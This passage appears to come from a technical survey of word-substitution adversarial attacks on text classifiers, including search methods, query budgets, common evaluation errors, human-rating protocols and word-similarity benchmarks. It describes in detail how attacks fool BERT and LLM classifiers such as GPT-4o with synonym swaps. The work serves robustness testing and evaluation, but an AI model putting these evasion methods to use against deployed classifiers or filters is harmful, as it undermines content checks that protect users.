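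This ordering requires more testing at the start, because PWWS tries every candidate for every word before it replaces anything. It also chooses each replacement by its effect on the original text, whereas TextFooler tests candidates in the text as altered so far. PWWS can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another, choosing a common name that does not occur in training texts with the true label. The new name is not a synonym of the old one, so a classifier that reacts to the change may be responding to real evidence.

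A good word order mainly reduces the number of words an attack has to replace, so it matters most when the rules allow only a few replacements. Ren and colleagues attacked a convolutional classifier on IMDB that was 86.55% accurate. Replacing words in reading order, with the most damaging synonym for each, reduced accuracy to 10.00%. Ordering them by saliency alone reduced it to 9.64%, and PWWS reduced it to 5.50%. The share of words replaced differed more, at about 15% in reading order and 3.8% for PWWS. Jin and colleagues found a larger effect on accuracy. When they chose the words at random, BERT's accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. They held the share of replaced words fixed, while the reading-order attack could continue until the label changed.

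### Keeping several options open

Suppose the rules allow only two replacements in the invented review. The greedy search uses "captivating" and "crafty", which brings the score to 0.55 and leaves the label unchanged. If "captivating" and "mild" together would have brought it to 0.47, the search missed a pair that changes the label, because it had used both replacements before it reached "gentle", the word that "mild" would replace.

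One remedy is to consider every remaining word at every step. With 20 words and 8 candidates each, making three replacements this way takes 160 + 152 + 144 = 456 queries, compared with 20 + 24 = 44 for a search that ranks the words first. Beam search also keeps several partly altered texts at once. The number it keeps is the beam width, and a width of one is the same as greedy search, as the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains. In one test in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), doubling the width from four to eight raised the success rate only from 95.0% to 95.6%, while the average number of queries rose from 10,766 to 19,810.

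Genetic search, which Alzantot and colleagues used in 2018, keeps a population of altered texts. It starts with 60 copies of the original and changes one word in each, picking the word at random but favouring words with many neighbours. It tests up to four replacements for that word and keeps the one that most raises the wrong label's probability. That probability is the text's fitness. To make the next generation, the search draws pairs of parents at random, favouring fitter texts. Each child takes the word at each position from one parent or the other at random, then undergoes one more change. The fittest text also passes unchanged into the next generation. The search ends when the classifier gives a text the wrong label, or after 20 generations.

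In the example, one parent might contain "captivating" and the other "mild", and a child could inherit both. Alzantot and colleagues compared the full method with repeated single-word changes and no population. On IMDB reviews, with both methods limited to changing 20% of the words, using a population raised the success rate from 52% to 97%. However, it requires many queries, since a generation of 60 texts can take 240.

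### When the tester sees only the label

All of these methods need probabilities, but many services return only a label. Deleting one word seldom changes the label, so nearly every word would have an importance of zero. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) therefore search in the opposite direction, starting from a text that already has the wrong label.

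One attack replaces randomly chosen words with random neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings until the label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time while the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic search improves the resulting text, using the sentence encoder's similarity score as the fitness and discarding any text the classifier labels correctly. Against BERT on IMDB, the first stage alone changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring original words cut this to 6.0%, and adding the genetic search cut it to 3.1%.

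BERT's accuracy under this attack was 1.1%, compared with 13.6% under TextFooler, which uses the model's probabilities. Having less information is unlikely to improve a search, so the gap more likely comes from the attacks' different rules. TextFooler rejects any replacement that takes sentence similarity below a minimum, while the label-only attack raises similarity as far as it can but requires no minimum. Maheshwary and colleagues also give no query counts, so their attack may have used far more queries than TextFooler.

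### Better search or looser constraints

The same doubt applies to the results that made TextFooler well known. Jin and colleagues compared its 99.7% success rate on IMDB, with 5.1% of words changed, to the genetic attack's 97.0%, with 14.7% changed. The difference may not reflect a better search, because the two groups had trained separate classifiers and Alzantot and colleagues had cut their reviews to 100 words. Morris and colleagues point out that the attacks also differed in how similar a replacement had to be. TextFooler accepted words with a cosine of 0.5 or more, while the genetic attack required 0.75.

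To separate the effects of the search method and the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, first under TextFooler's constraints and then under their own stricter ones.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy, words ranked first | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
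| Stricter | Greedy, words ranked first | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

(The 86.6% given earlier for TextFooler on this dataset equals the success rate implied by Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so it probably comes from their run rather than this one.)

Under the same constraints, the older genetic search had a success rate 3.9 percentage points higher than TextFooler's greedy search, but it used about 42 times as many queries. Changing the constraints changed the greedy search's success rate by 80.5 points. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's higher reported success came from looser constraints, not a better search. They tested a different classifier and shorter texts than the original comparison, but the constraints had so much more effect than the search method that the conclusion is probably right.

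*Searching for a Search Method* compared the success rates of search methods at different query limits on Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. Ranking the words first did best when queries were few. At higher limits, greedy search over all words and beam search overtook it, while genetic search lagged behind, so a tester who can make more queries need not use genetic search. For routine tests, ranking is a sensible default, with beam search as a check on a smaller sample.

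### Search methods from 2026

Recent work has tried to get more from each query. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, attack classifiers that return only a label, under limits as low as 50 queries for a Rotten Tomatoes sentence and 400 for an IMDB review. They begin with the same random replacements as Maheshwary and colleagues, then pick one of the changed words at random and propose another synonym for it. Before spending a query, the program calculates an acceptance value for moving from the current text x to the proposed text x′:

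α = min(1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / (π(x) g(x′ | x)))

The score π combines the text's quality with how often changes at the chosen position have produced a wrong label so far. Quality covers sentence similarity, the share of words changed, grammar and fluency. The factor g depends on the two texts' similarity to the original and adjusts for how readily the search moves in each direction. The program queries the classifier only if α exceeds a random number, so most weak proposals need no query. It can also return to a word it has already changed. This method is called Metropolis–Hastings sampling. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) describes an earlier attack of this kind, which succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, the same rate as the genetic attack it was compared with.

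The results for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes come from 500 sentences:

| Query limit | TextFooler, success | Label-only attacks, success | Words changed, 2020 label-only attack | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 51.9% | 93.6% | 27.2% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 24.1% | 12.1% |

The label-only attacks have the same success rate because they use the same starting procedure, and success depends only on whether that procedure finds a wrong label. LBA improves on the others by reaching a less altered text within the query limit. The large gap between TextFooler and the others is little evidence of how useful probabilities are to an attack, because TextFooler uses about 20 queries to rank the words of an average sentence and has to meet a minimum sentence similarity that the random start does not. When ten volunteers labelled a sample of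 LBA's altered sentences from the 100-query runs, only 70.4% of their answers were correct, so many of these successes may not be errors by the classifier.

Guo and colleagues also attacked three language models acting as classifiers, all old by 2026 standards. With 50 queries per sentence, the attack's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes was 96.6% against Vicuna, 89.6% against LLaMA 2 and 71.7% against GPT-4o.

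*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, by Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), returns to genetic search. Their attack, GAversary, stores each altered text as a list of positions and new words. It looks for candidates that suit the four words on either side of the word being replaced, and keeps the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. They compared it with BAE and A2T, an attack that ranks words using the classifier's gradients.

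| Target and dataset | Original accuracy | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 84.2% | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| | | A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| | | GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| BERT, AG News | 95.1% | BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| | | A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| | | GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

GAversary does the most damage in both cases, but it also changes the most words, uses the most queries and sets no constraint on part of speech or similarity, so the comparison can't show that genetic search caused the damage. In one of its outputs, tears "cascade over per screen" instead of "the screen". Its accuracy figures for Rotten Tomatoes imply a success rate of 76.8%. In the test by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler's greedy search achieved 91.1% against another copy of BERT with 77 queries and more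 constraints. Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary where exposing weaknesses matters more than keeping the text intact, so it is a poor choice for testing synonyms.

### Errors that make comparisons misleading

Readers can easily overlook unequal query budgets when a paper reports a single average. Li and Yang reduced queries by learning from earlier attempts. They fitted a simple model to past queries to predict which words were worth replacing, and they preferred synonyms in a direction that had already lowered the classifier's confidence. For TextFooler's search against BERT on IMDB, this cut the average from 1,134 queries to 404, with almost the same accuracy under attack. They also reported a fall from 6,493 to 212 for genetic search, but this comparison is less reliable because they took the first figure from another paper and used a different population size and number of generations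 in their own version. Researchers can compare searches more fairly by reporting success at several query limits, counting every query, including those used for ranking, and running each randomised search more than once.

Comparisons of search methods should also use the same constraints. In their 2019 work on synonym encoding, Wang and colleagues gave a greedy search, PWWS and a genetic search the same synonym sets, so that differences in the candidate words would not be mistaken for differences in the search. A tester should also match the similarity thresholds, the maximum share of words replaced and the text against which the attack measures similarity. In Jin and colleagues' paper, the attack compares each candidate text with the original according to the description, but with the current version according to the pseudocode.

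The third error is to count texts that the classifier already had wrong as successes for the attack. Maheshwary and colleagues list PWWS with a success rate of 43.3% against a convolutional classifier on AG News, which is 100% minus the accuracy under attack of 56.7%. But the classifier was only 90.6% accurate before the attack, so the attack changed the label of 37.4% of the texts it had right. The error grows as the classifier gets weaker. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, A2T reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 76.8% to 44.3%, a true success rate of 42.4%. Counting the texts that were already wrong would raise it to 55.7%.

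## Checking with people whether the meaning survived

Even a success rate free of all these errors can include texts whose meaning has changed. Only human readers can judge that, and the early papers used few of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted two human judges for the TextFooler paper and three each for the BAE and BERT-ATTACK papers. Larger studies have since found that most texts produced by the common attacks lose some of their meaning, although a majority keep their label.

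### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Morris and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had asked raters the wrong question. Raters asked how similar two texts are tend to give a high score to any pair that shares most of its words. For example, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The two versions look much alike but differ on whether the film is memorable.

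Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts side by side, with the changed characters highlighted. They asked people to rate how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and collected ten ratings of each. They proposed that an altered text should average at least 4 ("agree").

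TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of the 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70. The genetic attack scored lower even though it requires closer synonyms, and Morris and colleagues guess that TextFooler did better because of its sentence-encoder check. The comparison is loose because TextFooler was attacking BERT and the genetic attack a recurrent network. Raters also disagreed a good deal, with the most popular answer to a question drawing only about five of the ten votes on average.

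### Letting people set the thresholds

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to tighten the attack. They asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, compared the answers with the words' cosine similarity in counter-fitted embeddings, and set the minimum at 0.90. Keeping that minimum, they ran the attack at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts from each. They chose 0.98, where the average answer reached "agree". The stricter version of TextFooler, which the paper calls TFAdjusted, uses both thresholds and a grammar checker.

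The 0.98 figure applies to a BERT sentence encoder tuned on similarity ratings. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose scores are on a different scale, so a tester can't use the same number with that encoder.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
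| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Of the three constraints, the word threshold limited the attack most. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%. On its own, even a sentence threshold as high as 0.98 hardly restrained the attack on long reviews, probably because a few new words barely move the vector of a 200-word text.

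As an estimate of how often BERT fails on real synonyms, 13.9% could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because an average rating of 4.06 can include individual texts that most people would reject, and too low because the thresholds also exclude good replacements. For example, one sentence in the paper's appendix ends "otherwise, this could be a passable date film". TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and BERT went from 99.1% confident that the review was negative to 86.6% confident that it was positive. Few readers would say that the verdict had changed, so this looks like a real error by the classifier. TFAdjusted found no successful substitution for the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues also raise this objection, and in their own ratings people accepted many replacements that scored below both thresholds.

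### From single replacements to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual word replacements. They ran four attacks against BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, then sampled 100 replacements from each attack. Five people rated each replacement from 1 to 7 after seeing two 11-word fragments with the changed word highlighted. Other raters saw only pairs of words, without a sentence. In a trial run of the word-pair task, many raters agreed that "good" and "bad" preserve meaning. The researchers then added a note explaining that two words can fit the same context and still mean different things. They also included pairs with known answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance", and rejected raters who got them wrong.

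TextFooler's 24% was the highest share of replacements rated above "somewhat agree", against 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE. But an attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if all of its replacements are acceptable. They estimated the share of valid texts by assuming that each replacement has the same chance p of being acceptable, whatever the others are like. A text with i replacements is then valid with probability p^i. For TextFooler this gives:

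- one replacement: 0.24
- two replacements: 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.058
- three replacements: 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.014

Weighting these by how many texts have one replacement, two, three and so on gives the overall share:

P(valid) = P(1) p + P(2) p² + P(3) p³ + …

The share of successful attacks that preserved meaning was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-ATTACK and about 1% for BAE. These figures are the basis for the paper's headline claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

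Other figures in the paper can be used to check the arithmetic. When the researchers ran TextFooler on the AG News training set, 11% of the altered texts differed from the original in only one or two words. The formula gives its highest value if all of those had one replacement and all the rest had three, which works out to 0.11 × 0.24 + 0.89 × 0.014, or 3.9%. On Yelp, where 26% of the texts had one or two changes, the highest value is 7.3%. An estimate of 4% for the two datasets together is therefore about what the formula should produce.

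The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Hauser and colleagues admit that it is false but argue that it makes the attacks look more successful than they are. Most attacks pick the last replacement for its similarity to the original, so it tends to be better than the earlier ones. Suppose the two replacements in a text have a 0.10 and a 0.38 chance of being acceptable, an average of 0.24. The probability that both are acceptable is 0.038, lower than the 0.058 we get by using the average for each. They also expect readers to become less forgiving as the changes add up.

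Dependence can also raise the share of valid texts, because some texts offer plenty of good synonyms and others hardly any. Suppose the chance that a replacement is good is 0.40 in half of the texts and 0.08 in the other half, again averaging 0.24. With three replacements each, (0.40³ + 0.08³)/2, or 3.2%, of the texts would be valid, more than twice the share under independence. In the extreme case, where every text has the same number of replacements and they are either all good or all bad, 24% would be valid however many words had changed. We can't tell from the ratings which effect is stronger, because people judged separate fragments and never all the replacements in one text.

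The 24% also has a sampling error of about eight points either way, because it comes from only 100 replacements. Cubing the ends of that range gives 0.4% and 3.3%, so "96% to 99%" is more exact than the evidence allows. The broader finding is much safer, because even in the extreme case three quarters of TextFooler's texts have a changed meaning.

Hauser and colleagues also measured how much the attacks depend on loose rules. PWWS, BERT-ATTACK and BAE set no minimum similarity between a word and its replacement. The researchers applied TextFooler's lenient minimum to all three, a cosine similarity of 0.5 in counter-fitted embeddings.

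| Attack | AG News, no floor | AG News, floor of 0.5 | Yelp, no floor | Yelp, floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 16.4% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 79.4% | 20.7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

TextFooler's success rate was also higher because it measured sentence similarity against the previous version of a text instead of the original. Measuring against the original, at the same threshold, cut its success rate from 85.0% to about 25% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because a cosine threshold also removes some good replacements. But much of the published success depended on words and texts that would have failed the attacks' own kind of similarity measure if it had been applied consistently.

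### When the label survives and the meaning does not

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people about labels as well as meaning. Their results suggest that flaws in the similarity measure do not explain most of TextFooler's successes, even if only a few percent of its texts preserve meaning.

They ran nine attacks against classifiers trained on IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, and kept texts of up to 50 words. Each of their 378 participants read five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, labelled each one positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it. Later they saw four other altered texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning survived as 1 ("no"), 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") or 4 ("yes"). The table shows five of the attacks. The "faster genetic attack" is a quicker version of the 2018 method.

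| Source of text | Participants gave the dataset's label | Participants suspected a computer | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

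Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks did not cause all of that. A rough correction is possible. Let s be the share of altered texts whose correct label has really flipped, and suppose that readers make mistakes at the same rate on every text. The share of answers that match the old label is then

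0.888 × (1 − s) + 0.112 × s

Setting this equal to 0.719 gives s = 0.22 for all nine attacks combined, 0.43 for BAE and 0.04 for TextFooler. If the altered texts became so ambiguous that readers split evenly, these shares would double to 0.44 overall, 0.86 for BAE and 0.07 for TextFooler. Each attack had about 210 labels on average, so TextFooler's figure could be off by several percentage points. Still, the difference between TextFooler's texts and the originals was not statistically significant, while readers' labels for BAE's texts were close to what coin tosses would give.

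TextFooler's texts mostly kept their label but scored about halfway between "somehow" and "almost" for preserving meaning. Both results can hold because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive or negative. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) reproduces a Rotten Tomatoes sentence in which the director Payne "has created a beautiful canvas" and the actor Nicholson "proves once again that he's the best brush in the business". TextFooler changed "created a beautiful canvas" to "fabricated a sumptuous canvas" and "proves" to "testifies". "Testifies" is wrong here and "fabricated" suggests deceit, but the sentence is still obviously praise.

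Such a text contains two errors that a tester wants to tell apart. The similarity measure wrongly accepted "testifies" as a synonym, and the classifier wrongly changed the label. For sentiment, most of TextFooler's successes therefore seem to be real classifier errors, though few show how the classifier treats synonyms. BAE's successes are weak evidence of either classifier errors or the treatment of synonyms, because so many of its texts no longer clearly fit the original label. The claim in the title of Hauser and colleagues' paper, *BERT is Robust!*, follows only if one limits the test to changes that preserve meaning.

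The average percentages do not describe each attack's typical output, because Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately sampled texts across the whole range from lightly altered to 40% altered. They found that altering more words made texts more suspicious and less clear but had no measurable effect on whether people gave them their original label. All the texts were reviews, and people might judge news topics differently.

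### People who write the substitutions themselves

Programs often damage the meaning of a text when they replace words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could do better. The researchers recruited 43 people to attack a classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that was 93.8% accurate on IMDB. After three practice tasks, each person got four reviews and had to make at least 15 attempts on each, replacing single words without changing the meaning or breaking the grammar. After every attempt, the screen showed the classifier's prediction and coloured the words that most influenced it. The researchers then ran TextFooler and other attacks on the same 170 reviews and had separate raters score the sentiment of every version.

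| Who chose the words | Success rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Sentiment-preserving successes per 100 reviews | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28 | 10.9 |
| Faster genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92 | 515 |

(The fourth column multiplies the two before it. It is approximate, because the researchers left out texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral. The query counts cover only successes that kept their sentiment, and the count for people omits the queries needed to colour the words.)

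People needed far fewer queries to fool the classifier, but their texts were the least likely to keep the original sentiment. The sentiment survived in 58% of their successful attempts, compared with 90% of their failed ones. This suggests that many people, despite instructions not to, made the review more positive or more negative, in which case the classifier was right to change its answer. Watching a score and trying to move it seems to have led them to change the sentiment, much as an automatic search favours the candidates that move the score most. In the practice task, which had no rules about meaning or grammar, they succeeded on 86% of reviews.

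Among the successful attacks that kept their sentiment, the human texts did not read significantly more naturally than the programs' texts. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that people can easily write adversarial examples that the algorithms miss. It also doesn't show that good adversarial examples are rare, since TextFooler produced 92 successful attacks that kept their sentiment for every 100 reviews.

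That last figure needs the same qualification as before, because long reviews repeat their verdict many times and can keep their labels after replacements that would reverse the meaning of a single sentence. One review complains that big stars took part in "one of the dullest movies" its author had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the raters still gave the review the most negative score possible because the rest of it was clearly negative. The classifier did make a mistake on the whole review, but replacing "dullest" with "neatest" doesn't test how it handles synonyms.

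### Measuring suspicion

Morris and colleagues also mixed original sentences with ones altered by TextFooler and asked people which ones a computer had altered. People were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With TFAdjusted, they were right 58.8% of the time. Both this question and the one Dyrmishi and colleagues asked allowed only two answers.

Tonni and colleagues instead had raters use a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The raters judged about 3,000 versions of Rotten Tomatoes sentences, a fifth of which were originals. The originals averaged 2.05, TextFooler's sentences 2.24 and BAE's 2.68. The difference between TextFooler and the originals was not quite statistically significant.

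The share of altered texts that people detect on this scale depends on the cutoff. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, it is 27%. If anything above 1 counts, it is 71%, which Tonni and colleagues note is closer to the 60.3% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. The similarity is misleading because the same cutoff makes 61% of the originals suspicious, compared with 21.4% in the other study. With either cutoff, the share of suspicious texts is only about ten points higher for altered texts than for originals, compared with 39 points for Dyrmishi and colleagues. The heavily altered texts in that earlier study may explain some of this difference. The two studies also disagree about BAE. Its texts were the most suspicious of the four attacks in one study and among the least suspicious of the nine in the other.

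Individual judgements of suspicion are unreliable. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score for only 43. Expectations also affect scores a little. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told raters that most of the sentences were altered. The average score rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered sentences, but it rose more for originals, from 2.05 to 2.42, so the warning made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart.

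### Whether the changes need to be subtle

These measurements assume that it matters whether readers find an altered text suspicious. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) dispute this for security research. They argue that researchers have mixed up several uses of altered texts, including security, evaluation and making extra training data, and so have lost sight of what real attackers want. An attacker who only needs a message to get past a program and reach its readers may not care how odd it looks. Chen and colleagues recommend testing on security tasks and imitating attackers' goals, and they propose a simple rule-based attack in place of elaborate methods that preserve qualities attackers don't need.

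This conflicts with Dyrmishi and colleagues' demand for natural texts less than it seems to, because the two papers concern different readers. Tonni and colleagues give the example of a fake product review, which fails if shoppers dismiss it as machine-made. Morris and colleagues describe the opposite case, an illegally copied document whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the situation and ask researchers to state which situation they mean.

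For a tester, it is simplest to choose the standard by the purpose of the test.

| Purpose | What people should confirm |
|---|---|
| Finding errors in a classifier | The correct label has not changed |
| Testing how it handles synonyms | Every replacement preserves the meaning in its sentence |
| Making extra training texts | The correct label has not changed, since a wrong one would teach the model an error |
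| Imitating someone who deceives readers | The message survives and readers do not suspect an alteration |
| Imitating someone whose readers do not mind | The message survives |

Chen and colleagues' argument therefore means that some security work doesn't need natural text, but meaning still matters when the claim is about synonyms.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed having a language model make the judgements instead. Unlike a cosine threshold, a prompted model can directly judge what the tester cares about, such as whether "recommend" and "urge" mean the same in a particular review. Tonni and colleagues trained a model on their human ratings to predict how suspicious a sentence would seem, then used its scores in an attack to produce less suspicious texts.

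Testers should check a model judge against people before relying on it. They can give it texts that people have already rated, using the same question wording and rating scale, and compare how closely it agrees with the average rating to how closely one person agrees with the rest. They should check each attack separately, because a judge that easily rejects BAE's unrelated words may still accept TextFooler's synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. A model may also have been trained on public reviews and their star ratings, and could then give an altered review its original label from memory even though the substituted words indicate the opposite one.

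Using the same model to filter texts during the attack and to evaluate the final results is also risky. If the attack keeps only texts that pass a model's check, the search will tend to find texts that pass because of the model's errors, as happened with sentence encoders. The final evaluation therefore needs a different judge, preferably people. The target classifier should not be used for either task, because the test is meant to find its errors.

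### A protocol for human checks

The following steps apply to the texts that an attack reports as successes. They assume that the tester has already built a reasonable substitution set. Chiang and Lee's findings show that the usual filters cannot guarantee one.

1. **Draw the sample at random from the successes.** Sample each attack and dataset separately, and keep the natural mix of lightly and heavily altered texts. Sampling evenly by the number of changes is useful for studying their effect, but then the average no longer describes the attack.

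2. **Ask for the label without showing the original.** Show one text at a time, offer the classifier's labels and add "cannot tell", so that ambiguous texts do not become random votes. Nobody should see two versions of the same text.

3. **Ask about meaning side by side.** Highlight every changed word and use a statement like the one in Morris and colleagues' study, with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Avoid the word "similar". Explain with an example that "good" and "bad" fit the same sentence but mean different things. For long texts, show each replacement with enough context to settle its sense, then ask about the text as a whole, which avoids having to assume that replacements are independent.

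4. **Ask about suspicion only if the purpose requires it.** Use a graded scale, decide beforehand which scores will count as suspicion, and give every rater the same information about how many texts are altered.

5. **Include unaltered originals as controls.** About half of the texts in the label and suspicion tasks should be originals. In the meaning task, plant a few pairs with obvious answers, and exclude raters who miss them or who finish too fast to have read the texts.

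6. **Collect enough ratings for each text.** If each person labels correctly 88.8% of the time and mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 97% of the time and a majority of five about 99%. Five is a sensible number for labels. Opinions about meaning vary more, so ten is better there, at least for borderline texts. Record raters' command of the language too, since Dyrmishi and colleagues found that native speakers judged meaning preservation more harshly than people with limited English.

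7. **Set the pass mark before looking at the results.** An average of 4 out of 5 for meaning is a reasonable choice. Report the share of texts that pass as well as the average, because an average of 3.3 could come from uniform doubt or from a mixture of good and terrible texts.

8. **Report the results per attempted attack.** Give the original success rate, the share of successes that kept their label, the share that kept their meaning, and the same label and suspicion figures for the controls. Multiplying the success rate by the label share gives the number of real errors per 100 attempts. Publish the exact questions, the number of raters and the individual ratings, so that others can apply a different pass mark.

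## Comparing embeddings with human judgements of single words

TextFooler's counter-fitted embeddings matched people's ratings of word similarity better than any others at the time, but people accepted only about a quarter of TextFooler's replacements in context. An embedding can evidently do well on a test of word similarity and still supply bad replacements, partly because of the questions people answer in these tests and partly because of how the score is calculated.

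### From ratings to a score

Researchers give people a list of word pairs to rate and average the ratings for each pair. They then compute the cosine similarity of the same pairs and check whether the two lists put the pairs in the same order. They compare orders because a rating of 7 out of 10 and a cosine of 0.7 are on different scales. The usual score is Spearman's correlation, written ρ. If d is the difference between a pair's rank in one list and its rank in the other, and n is the number of pairs, then without ties

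ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A score of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no overall tendency either way. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Word pair | Similarity rating, 0 to 10 | Rank | Cosine | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coast, shore | 9.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| car, bike | 5.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 4 | 4 |
| clothes, closet | 2.0 | 3 | 0.60 | 3 | 0 |
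| expensive, cheap | 1.0 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| banjo, gravy | 0.3 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Without "expensive" and "cheap", the score would be 0.8. If the raters had instead judged how closely the words are related, they might well have put "expensive" and "cheap" second, "clothes" and "closet" third, and "car" and "bike" fourth. The cosines give the same order, so the same embedding would score 1.

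Spearman's correlation also depends only on the order of the cosines, not their size. If all five cosines were squeezed between 0.90 and 0.99 in the same order, ρ would not change. A high ρ therefore doesn't help a tester decide whether to accept replacements with cosines above 0.5 or above 0.9.

### How far people agree

People disagree in their ratings of word pairs, which affects how to read a model's score. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, calculated that two raters of an older dataset, WordSim-353, had an average correlation of 0.61. A model from 2012 had reached 0.71 on the same dataset, but that was its correlation with the average of all raters, which is steadier than any individual's ratings. The fairer human figure is the correlation between one rater and the average of the others, which was 0.756.

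If raters' errors are independent, one rater's correlation with the average of a large group is roughly the square root of the correlation between two raters. For WordSim-353 this gives √0.61 = 0.78, close to the measured value. For SimLex-999, where pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.67, it gives about 0.82. A model can exceed these values by predicting the group's average better than a typical rater does, but further gains may only reflect the habits of those particular raters.

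### What the human data measure

WordSim-353 has 353 word pairs that people scored from 0 for "totally unrelated" to 10 for "VERY closely related". The instructions used the word "similarity" but told raters to count antonyms as similar, so the dataset mostly measures association. For example, "coffee" and "cup" scored 6.8, higher than "car" and "train", and "movie" and "theater" scored 7.7.

Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to separate similarity from association. They took 900 pairs from a free-association experiment, so the words in each are associated to some degree whether or not they are similar. They made the other 99 by pairing words at random and dropping any pairs that were associated. The set has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. The instructions used synonyms such as "cup" and "mug" to explain similarity, and gave "car" and "tyre" as an example of words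 that are related but not similar. Five hundred people took part, and about 50 rated each pair on a slider from 0 to 6. The researchers excluded 99 people, mostly because their ratings were out of line with everyone else's, which left at least 36 ratings for every pair. Participants agreed most about adjectives, perhaps because many adjectives lie on a single scale, as "cold" and "warm" do.

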